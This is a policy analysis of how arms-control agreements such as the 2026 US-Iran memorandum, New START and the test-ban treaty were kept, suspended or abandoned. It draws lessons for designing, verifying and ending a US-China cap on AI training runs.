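On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association points out that nuclear talks were under way at the time. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and tightened its control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. A ceasefire followed in early April. On 17 June the two governments signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, and Pakistan signed as mediator and witness.

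The memorandum had 14 points, most of which appear in Reuters' *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (2026). The two countries declared a permanent end to military operations and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal, which they could extend by mutual consent. The United States would end its naval blockade within 30 days. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass safely and without charge for 60 days. The United States also promised to work with regional partners on a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran's economy, and to end its sanctions on a schedule to be set in the final deal.

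The nuclear terms were less detailed and included nothing like the numerical limits of 2015. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and would at minimum have to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Until a final deal was reached, Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

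Parts of the text read like a binding agreement. The two governments "undertake" and "commit" to do things, and Iran "shall not" develop nuclear weapons. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument. In July an Iranian spokesman accused the United States of violating its obligations, which may have been ordinary diplomatic language or may mean that Iran considered the text binding.

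The memorandum was also made in the name of both countries' allies, but Israel did not sign it. The International Law and Security Forum explains that the memorandum could not legally bind Israel unless Israel joined explicitly, authorised the United States to sign on its behalf, or came under a binding Security Council resolution with the same terms. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing would have the same limitation, so developers might move large training runs to countries that had not joined.

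Senators of both parties invoked the review act before they had seen the text. The White House sent the text of this political commitment to Congress on 18 June, a day after the signing, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). Congress received it promptly, but the act was less effective at delaying implementation. On 22 June the Treasury Department issued a licence that paused sanctions on Iranian oil. FDD (2026), a think tank that criticised the memorandum, argued that this appeared to break the act's 30-day ban on sanctions relief.

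The ban applied if the memorandum counted as a nuclear agreement, which was open to dispute because it left most nuclear questions for later. Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* argues that it did count, because Iran promised not to build weapons or change its programme. That seems the better reading, since the statute covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran". Bridgeman (2026), in *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, wanted Congress to repeal the act so that the memorandum could go ahead without anyone ignoring the law. Jonas and Davidson had identified the underlying problem in 2022, when they listed the lack of recourse against a lawless executive among the act's failures.

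The memorandum broke down within three weeks, before the 30-day review would have ended. The main dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz. After Iranian attacks on commercial ships, the United States began a new series of strikes on 7 July. The next day Trump called the ceasefire deal "over", according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). On 13 July he announced that the naval blockade would return. The next day, Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) reported that each government had accused the other of breaking the memorandum first, but neither had formally declared it void.

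By December 2026 the memorandum had failed in practice. The 60 days had ended on 17 August without a final deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). On 4 December Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two governments had no direct talks planned and remained far apart. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and the blockade before any meeting, and American officials refused to make concessions just to meet. Qatar had proposed another interim deal, in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets in return for inspectors' access to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran was still studying this proposal, Xinhua reported, and the White House had not responded.

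### Whether a treaty would have lasted

If Obama had secured a Senate-ratified treaty in 2015, Trump would have found it harder to leave the deal. Even with all 46 Democrats and independents, Obama would have needed 21 Republican votes for a two-thirds majority, and Trump would then have had to overrule those Republicans to withdraw. The treaty could also have required a year's notice of withdrawal, which would have given those senators and the European governments time to resist.

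A law repealing the sanctions would also have kept the relief in place by default. Under the actual deal, the president had to keep renewing waivers, and the relief would have ended if he stopped. After a repeal, he would have had to impose new sanctions to end it, although emergency powers would probably have let him do much of that alone. An AI cap that depended on repeated presidential waivers or orders could also end through inaction.

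Trump could have withdrawn from a treaty too, and the Senate would almost certainly have rejected the deal as a treaty, because 42 senators supported it and 67 votes were needed. A congressional-executive agreement would also have failed, because neither house had a majority for the deal. Tougher terms might have won more votes, but many Republicans opposed any uranium enrichment by Iran, and Iran was very unlikely to agree to stop entirely.

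The realistic alternative to a political commitment was probably no long-term deal, or more extensions of the 2013 freeze. The commitment kept Iran within the deal's main limits for about three and a half years, from January 2016 to July 2019. That was a poor result for limits meant to last 10 or 15 years, but an AI cap that lasted three and a half years would cover several generations of models.

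The deal's weak legal form and short life both resulted from a lack of Republican support. No Republican senator supported it in the September 2015 vote. Obama chose a form that could survive without them, and a Republican successor had little to lose at home by leaving. New START, which Obama also negotiated, won 13 Republican votes and stayed in force throughout Trump's first term. The comparison is imperfect, because New START limited Russia and the United States equally and had a fixed term. Still, it suggests support from the other party protects an agreement more than its legal form does.

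Trump both signed the Islamabad memorandum and later declared it over, so partisan opposition does not explain its failure. Support for it did not follow party lines either. Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It* (2026) reports criticism from Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, told Roll Call that the reported terms were essentially a surrender but that he would support them to end the war. Making the memorandum binding would not have settled what "best efforts" required of Iran in the Strait of Hormuz.

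An AI cap that Trump negotiated might have broader support than Obama's Iran deal did, since seventeen Democratic senators have already asked for talks with China. If enough Republicans followed Trump, the next president might not target the cap. But it would need a much clearer rule than "best efforts", and a quick way to decide whether a training run had broken that rule.

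## What ratification did and did not prevent in nuclear arms control

New START had the bipartisan support that the Iran deal lacked, and both the United States and Russia had ratified it, but Russia stopped carrying out most of it in February 2023. The treaty's numerical limits stayed in place until it expired in February 2026, almost six years after the last inspections.

### Russia's suspension of New START

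New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the American Journal of International Law.

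Inspections stopped by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. Russia said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The treaty had an exemption clause, but the State Department argued that it covered only particular sites with particular problems. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to begin.

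President Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023 and signed it into law a week later. Kacprzyk (2023), in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, pointed out that inspections had already stopped, so the suspension only confirmed this. However, it also ended the sharing of data and notifications, which had continued until then.

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds for suspending New START. It accused the United States of a material breach, mainly for leaving converted launchers and bombers out of the count. TASS reported that the ministry also complained that Washington had backed Ukrainian attacks on bases the treaty covered. The ministry's second ground was a fundamental change of circumstances, saying the United States now wanted Russia's "strategic defeat". According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin also set political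 conditions, saying Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks.

On 14 March the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound. The United States had the better argument about changed circumstances. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke changed circumstances only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transforms what they still have to do. A state also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of international law, and much of the hostility Russia complained about followed its invasion of Ukraine. The charge about converted weapons is harder for outsiders to judge. The joint commission existed to settle technical disputes of this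 kind, but Russia refused to meet there.

Suspending New START also let Russia avoid the three months' notice required for withdrawal. The suspension took effect in a week. A state could avoid a long notice period in an AI agreement the same way, unless the agreement also restricted suspension.

| Part of New START | When it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020, by agreement; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 | Satellites |
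| Joint commission | Russia called off the November 2022 meeting | Diplomatic notes |
| Notifications of changes to forces | Russia in February 2023, the United States in June 2023 | Notices of missile launches and major exercises under older agreements |
| Data exchanged twice a year | Both countries in March 2023 | American totals, published in May 2023 |
| Numerical limits | 5 February 2026, when the treaty expired | A conditional Russian promise |

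The United States responded with countermeasures, which are breaches that international law permits when they are meant to push another state back into compliance. They must be proportionate and reversible. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. In March the United States withheld its regular data. From 1 June it also withheld technical data from missile tests and most notifications, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia did not return to compliance, and each country then knew less about the other.

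### The missing warhead count

Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits for the rest of the treaty's term. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it said Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. The department could not certify that Russia had complied, but it did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

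Analysts can count missile silos and submarines fairly well from satellite images, but they cannot see how many warheads each missile carries. Under New START, inspectors arriving at a missile base received a list of the number of warheads on each missile there, then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year, a small sample, but Russia could not know beforehand which missile they would pick. The State Department admitted that inspections would not have removed all doubt about the total.

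When the Senate consented to the ratification of New START, it required the executive branch to report every year on Russian compliance. That requirement remained in force after Russia suspended its participation, so the public learned that Russia may have exceeded a treaty limit. An act approving a congressional-executive agreement on AI could also require annual compliance reports.

### Limits without a treaty

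In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for one more year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump asked instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that neither Russia nor the United States was bound any longer, even by its earlier voluntary promises. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) says the two governments had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. Russia confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

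Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, wrote that the treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without restrictions for the first time in more than half a century. However, no treaty in force capped long-range nuclear weapons between October 1977, when the SALT I Interim Agreement expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect. For much of that time, Washington and Moscow observed unratified or expired limits, as Russia now says it is doing.

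Nobody outside the two governments can be certain whether they are still observing the limits. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged that the United States had not announced any increase in warheads but said it was ready to load stored ones onto its missiles, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, had warned senators that Russia might win a race to load stored warheads.

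Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Today, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*) and set no timetable (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

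The Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). These visits would take place before there was any limit to verify. The two countries could do the same with AI by opening a few data centres to each other before agreeing on a cap.

### The test ban that Russia un-ratified

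The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows what ratification achieves when a treaty never enters into force. The treaty takes effect only if 44 states ratify it, namely those that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Russia, China and Britain wanted a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, but the rule also gave the United States a veto.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the Senate had dealt with other agreements he wanted to defeat. In autumn 1999 Democrats demanded action, and the Republican leaders offered a vote within days. The Democrats accepted, then realised they would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few opponents insisted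 on going ahead. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect very small tests and might one day need to test its ageing warheads.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could do as the United States had done and remain a signatory without ratification. Both houses of parliament agreed without a vote against, and Putin signed the law revoking ratification on 2 November. The Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 did little harm to the United States at first, but it gave Russia an excuse to revoke its own ratification 24 years later.

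Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had a limited legal effect, because the treaty was not in force and its ban had never bound Russia. Until Russia announces that it will not join, it still has a signatory's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A single nuclear explosion would probably breach that duty, since the treaty is meant to prevent all of them. Two older treaties also forbid Russia to test in the atmosphere or to conduct underground nuclear explosions above 150 kilotons.

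Since then both governments have made nuclear testing seem more plausible. Putin had already said in February 2023 that Russia must be ready to test if the United States did, as RFE/RL's *West Warns Of Instability As Putin Suspends Russian Participation In Nuclear Treaty* (2023) reported. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights, and any explosive test would have to be carried out by the Energy Department, which is responsible for the warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify which he meant. A week after Trump's order, Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing for tests.

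In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available seismic data are inconclusive. Inspectors could visit the site if the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) were in force, but it isn't. The United States is also trying to improve its own detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled underground nuclear test.

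Kimball said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing in 2026, though he thought it was still exploring the options (Arms Control Association). Leaving aside the disputed small tests, the United States last tested in 1992, the Soviet Union in 1990 and China in 1996. Russia is the only one of these countries that ever ratified the test-ban treaty, and its testing record looks much like the others'. The moratorium seems to hold because countries fear setting off a new round of tests and can maintain their warheads without testing. A cap on AI training would have less support of this kind, because developers have no substitute for training that works nearly as well.

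### Three American withdrawals

The United States has left three ratified arms control treaties this century. Each required six months' notice, and each time the president gave it.

| Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | almost 30 years |
| INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | 31 years |
| Open Skies Treaty | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | almost 19 years |

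President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because he wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Trump left the INF Treaty after Russia deployed the 9M729, a missile the treaty prohibited. He said he withdrew from Open Skies because Russia limited observation flights, including those over Kaliningrad. Russia also left Open Skies, in December 2021.

None of the three notice periods led the president to reconsider. They did delay the forbidden activities. The United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the ABM Treaty ended, and it tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty did. In both cases, most of the preparation had taken place before the treaty ended. (The United States had suspended its INF obligations on the day it gave notice, so in that case it chose to wait before testing.)

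A developer could likewise use the notice period for leaving an AI cap to assemble chips and data, then start a very large training run as soon as the period ended. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would require a country to disable its large clusters before leaving. A milder rule could bar the country from adding chips to its large data centres during the notice period and let inspectors stay until the last day.

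### The president's power to leave alone

The main court case on treaty withdrawal arose from events in December 1978, when President Carter gave Taiwan one year's notice that the United States would end their mutual defence treaty, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed that decision.

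The Supreme Court ordered *Goldwater v. Carter* dismissed in December 1979, but the justices did not agree on a reason. Four thought it was a political question for the president and Congress to settle. Lewis Powell thought a court might decide such a case, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits. He relied on the president's power to recognise foreign governments, which would not help a president leaving an AI treaty.

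Presidents can still withdraw alone in practice, because they speak for the country abroad. Once the other government receives a withdrawal notice, it has little reason to ask whether the Senate agrees. Opponents at home must then turn to the courts, which have been unwilling to hear them. When 32 members of the House challenged the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, a federal judge dismissed the case, partly because individual members had no standing to sue.

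Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from Open Skies. The Trump administration did not wait, and the 2020 Justice Department opinion defended that decision. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested that law. It is the kind of formal opposition that Powell thought was missing in 1979, so a court might be more willing to hear a case about it.

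Senators could demand a similar law for an AI treaty. It would make it harder for a president to withdraw quietly, but it would not stop a president from neglecting the treaty, for instance by refusing visas to Chinese inspectors.

The Senate has more carefully guarded its role in making treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) quotes a condition in the Senate's 2010 resolution on New START that further arms reduction agreements "may be made only" through the Article II treaty process. The report adds that the executive branch could still make political commitments, so the condition would not stop Trump from accepting Putin's informal offer.

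### Why inspections failed first

Ratification did not stop the United States or Russia from leaving or suspending a treaty. The cases suggest that it matters what a treaty requires each side to do from day to day. Under New START, inspections stopped first, then meetings, then notifications and data exchanges. The limits on weapons lasted longest, and Russia says it still observes them. When Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, it also ended inspections and data exchanges.

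Inspections are fragile because they need constant cooperation. Officials must issue visas, clear aircraft to land and open the gates, and one refusal is enough to stop an inspection. Refusing is also easy, since a government can turn inspectors away without building any missiles. Staying under a numerical limit, by contrast, may require no action. Russia and the United States already had roughly the forces they wanted, and adding to them would have been expensive and might have provoked the other side.

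Some of these conditions would be reversed under an AI cap. Developers want to train larger models each year, so staying under the cap would get harder over time. A country could also exceed the cap much sooner after refusing inspections. Russia refused inspections for almost 1,300 days before New START expired, enough time for twelve consecutive training runs of 100 days each.

The INF Treaty is a warning about ending inspections too early. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, because both countries had destroyed their missiles a decade before. American intelligence officials believe that Russia began flight-testing the 9M729 missile later in the 2000s. Inspectors might not have caught it, since the treaty only let them visit declared sites. Even so, negotiators of an AI cap should probably not plan to wind down inspections after a few years without detected violations,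 especially if better training methods keep shrinking the sites that inspectors would need to check.

Some of New START's weaknesses look avoidable in an AI agreement. The agreement could limit how many data centres each government may exempt from inspection at once, which would stop either side from exempting all of them, as Russia did with its sites under New START. Inspectors could live near the largest data centres, as American and Soviet inspectors lived outside each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty, instead of flying in for each inspection. Chips that kept verifiable records of their work would reduce the need for visits, but only if a government that had stopped cooperating still handed over the records.

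Negotiators could also put the least controversial duties in a separate document. Russia and the United States kept notifying each other of missile launches throughout Russia's suspension of New START because they had promised to in a separate 1988 executive agreement. That agreement has outlasted every ratified treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, partly because it requires little and because neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. Advance notice of large AI training runs might survive a dispute over inspections in the same way, though developers would find it more revealing than a launch notice.

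It is harder to decide what should happen to the cap itself when inspections stop. The agreement could end the cap if a government refuses inspectors for, say, 30 days. The other country would then not have to keep restraining itself while its rival trained models in secret, and a government that valued the cap would have a reason to admit inspectors. But a similar rule in New START would have ended the numerical limits in 2022, when the United States and Russia were still willing to keep them.

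## Whether the legal form itself makes a promise credible

Ratification did not stop the United States or Russia from leaving arms treaties, but it might still help persuade a rival to believe a promise in the first place. Officials in Beijing cannot observe whether an American president intends to keep a cap on AI training, but they can observe how much effort the president puts into getting it approved.

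### The signalling argument

In signalling theory, an action reveals a government's intentions if it would be too burdensome for a government with different intentions to copy. Martin's *The President and International Commitments* (2003) applies this idea to American treaties. Martin argues that a president who could sign an executive agreement but instead spends months of effort and many political favours seeking the Senate's consent shows an intention to comply. Presidents should therefore use treaties for the agreements with the largest benefits, where being believed is worth the effort. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser at the State Department, said that ratifying a treaty sends the world a "powerful message".

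Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal credible: sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, usually punishment by voters. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon admits that real leaders do not always behave this way.

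A campaign for Senate approval can help make a president's promise credible in two ways. The president uses up favours that can't be recovered whatever happens later, and would look foolish abandoning the cap after telling the whole country it was essential.

Politicians do seem to notice such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon with members of Israel's parliament, found that both kinds affected how the members judged another country's resolve. But judging resolve is different from predicting whether a country will keep a training cap for five years.

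### When a Senate vote reveals intentions

Suppose a sincere American government would keep the cap, and an insincere one would secretly let its developers exceed it. China will restrain its own developers only if it believes the American promise. That restraint is worth 10 points to the sincere government but 6 to the insincere one, because China would eventually discover the violation and stop restraining its developers.

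In this example, either government could sign an executive agreement without lowering its payoff, so signing one does not persuade China, and both governments get 0. A treaty requires a Senate campaign, which lowers both governments' payoffs by the same amount. The table shows what each would gain from a treaty if China believed it.

| Cost of the Senate campaign | Sincere government | Insincere government | What China could infer from a treaty |
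|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | Nothing, since both would want one |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | The government is sincere |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | Neither government would seek one |

The choice of form separates sincere governments from insincere ones only if a government loses between 6 and 10 points on the campaign. In practice the loss varies from one president to the next, so a treaty would be weaker evidence of sincerity than the middle row suggests. If China initially thought the two kinds of government equally likely, and all sincere governments but only a third of insincere ones would go to the Senate, a treaty should raise China's confidence that the government is sincere from 50% to 75%.

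As the last row shows, a president can be sincere and still lack the votes for a treaty, so the absence of a treaty doesn't necessarily mean the president is insincere. Obama was in roughly that position with the Iran deal, which only 42 senators supported.

The example also assumes that complying is worth more than cheating, which may be wrong for AI. If a secret training run could give one country a decisive lead, Chinese restraint might be worth 15 points to an insincere government and only 10 to a sincere one. No Senate campaign could then show that a government was sincere, because an insincere government would undertake any campaign that a sincere one would.

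A penalty that falls only on violators would work better. If an insincere government expected to lose 16 points for breaking the cap, it would end up at −1 and have no reason to sign. The sincere government would keep all 10 of its points, whereas a Senate campaign that took away 8 points would leave it with 2. But if inspectors had only an even chance of catching a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points to deter the insincere government from signing.

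Martin's argument also applies less well to a cap that must outlast the president who negotiated it. A hard campaign for Senate approval in 2027 would be evidence of Trump's intentions, but much weaker evidence of the intentions of whoever takes office in January 2029. Votes from senators of the other party would strengthen that evidence a little.

### How long treaties and executive agreements last

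If presidents reserve treaties for their most serious promises, treaties should last longer than executive agreements. Nyarko tested this by measuring how long agreements stay on the official US list. Survival analysis made it possible to include agreements still in force when the data ended, counting them as having lasted at least that long.

Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to go out of force in any given year, and the difference remained statistically significant after Nyarko accounted for the president, subject, partner country and degree of divided government. A summary of *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* on its publisher's website reports the same pattern for treaties and comparable congressional-executive agreements, and likens a treaty to a "pinky promise".

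An earlier draft of *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* attributed the greater durability of treaties to the political effort of winning the Senate's consent, and concluded that foreign negotiators would trust treaties more. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the published version is more cautious about causes. That caution is sensible, because nobody assigned the agreements to one form or the other at random. Presidents and senators may choose the treaty form for agreements that they already expect to matter for decades, and those might have lasted just as long if they had been made as executive agreements. Controlling for subject removes only part of this problem, since one arms agreement can be far more important than another.

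Nyarko also left out how long the parties wanted each agreement to last. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) examined 76 US agreements from a random sample of UN treaty records. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end, and more likely to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count a series like that as several short-lived agreements, even though the cooperation continued.

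A planned end can make a promise more believable. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The 1962 agreement was a Senate-ratified treaty that dropped off the official list. A convention against racial discrimination is still on the list, but Koremenos thinks it arguably required less of the United States than the coffee agreements did.

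China might accept a position behind the United States for five years that it would refuse for thirty. Nyarko's study is good evidence that American treaties remain in force longer than executive agreements, but weak evidence that sending a particular five-year AI cap to the Senate would make either government more likely to keep it.

### Who insists on a treaty

The signalling argument also requires foreign governments to care which American procedure a president uses. Swaine re-examined three cases that scholars cite as evidence that they do. For SALT II, the US Senate insisted on a treaty instead of the form used for the SALT I Interim Agreement. Russia wanted the 2002 Treaty of Moscow (SORT) to be binding, but American senators demanded that it go to them as a treaty. Of the three foreign governments, only the Philippines wanted the US Senate's approval, in talks about American military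 bases. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate rejected the deal anyway.

Swaine also doubts that foreign governments usually know, before they commit themselves, which route a president will take. Chinese negotiators could solve this by asking for the text to specify the route. But if they behaved like the Russians in 2002, they would care more about whether the United States was legally bound than about which senators and representatives had voted.

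### Tying the next president's hands

Hathaway reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Martin because she asks what would restrain a later president. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), she responded to two scholars who thought treaties and congressional-executive agreements were about equally durable. She argued that international promises work best when a country's own courts enforce them, which favours agreements that Congress approves by statute.

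Her example of a statute that outlasts its agreement is a trade law that bars the government from raising tariffs to their old level without a new statute, even after the president leaves the deal. A president might accept such a law to bind a successor. The Senate might accept it because it cannot now stop presidents from leaving treaties it approved.

Writing the limit into American law so that it outlasts the agreement ties hands in Fearon's sense, because it makes backing out harder later. It addresses the problem of the next president much better than a difficult Senate campaign does. But if China left the agreement, American developers would still be bound by the cap until Congress changed the law. For AI, Congress could instead write the limit so that it survived an American withdrawal but lapsed if China withdrew or seriously violated the cap. Somebody would then have to decide whether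 China had committed a serious violation, and a president who wanted to escape the limit would have a reason to find that it had.

### Substance and monitoring

A legally binding agreement may still require very little. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates whether an agreement is binding from how much it demands and whether anyone checks compliance. SORT, a binding treaty, had no inspections, while the non-binding 2013 freeze with Iran let inspectors in every day.

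*Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses international lawyer Andrew Guzman's view that making an agreement binding is like writing it on special red paper to show that the parties mean it. Governments can also strengthen a promise through its other terms, or by staking their reputations on it in other ways. Raustiala agrees to some degree that the overall commitment matters more than its legal form.

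Guzman explains in *The Design of International Agreements* that stronger terms increase compliance by making the consequences of a violation worse, but leave the parties collectively worse off when a violation happens anyway. Automatic trade sanctions, for example, would discourage cheating on an AI cap. But if a developer exceeded the cap because it had miscounted its operations, the sanctions would hurt both economies over an honest mistake.

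Verification affects credibility more directly than legal form does, because a penalty deters a government only if it expects its rival to detect a violation. The technical doubts about detecting small training sites therefore matter for every legal form. If monitoring works, reciprocity can replace much of the formal punishment, since each government knows that if it cheats, the other will stop complying.

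Reciprocity weakens as an agreement approaches its end. Suppose each government gains 2 points a year from mutual restraint, and could gain 5 points once by cheating, after which the other would stop complying. With four years left, a government that cheated would lose 8 points in future gains from restraint, so it complies. With two years left, it would lose only 4, so it cheats. If both governments can foresee this, restraint may collapse even earlier. A five-year cap would be much safer if both sides expected to renew it, as the coffee producers did, than if they planned to race as soon as it expired.

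### How an AI agreement should end

Most proposals for AI limits concentrate on the restrictions and include little about how those restrictions would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a cap on training computation that the NATO countries and China have joined. Finke reviewed eight earlier arrangements, including START I, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement. They had rules for a country that wanted to leave, but none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

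Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. The member governments would then have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

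This makes it easier to sign an agreement before anyone knows what would count as safe enough. But it leaves that question, the hardest one, for later, and one government could let the cap lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke recognises that developers who expected a cap to expire could spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. Negotiators might therefore need to tighten the restrictions as the expiry date approached, which would make them harder to enforce.

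A government could leave earlier if extraordinary events justified it, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and started to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume larger runs in time to stay ahead. (The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months.)

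Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied. New START required three months and the ABM Treaty required six. MIRI's draft would require twelve.

A notice period calculated this way protects a member against an outsider better than it protects the two main members against each other. A developer that already had a large data centre would not need to build one, and could start a much larger training run on the day the notice period ended. The United States and China might therefore want longer notice from each other than from smaller members. Longer notice makes the promise stronger, but it also gives a government that feels threatened more reason to cheat without giving notice.

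Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Leaving out the right would bind both governments tightly on paper, but Finke expects that a government with too little freedom to leave would be more likely to violate the agreement.

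The proposal assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a country that still needs to trade with others. Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would still gain much from trade with countries that lacked it. If it would not, the threat of a bad reputation might fail to deter cheating just when cheating had become most attractive.

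### AI agents that obey treaties

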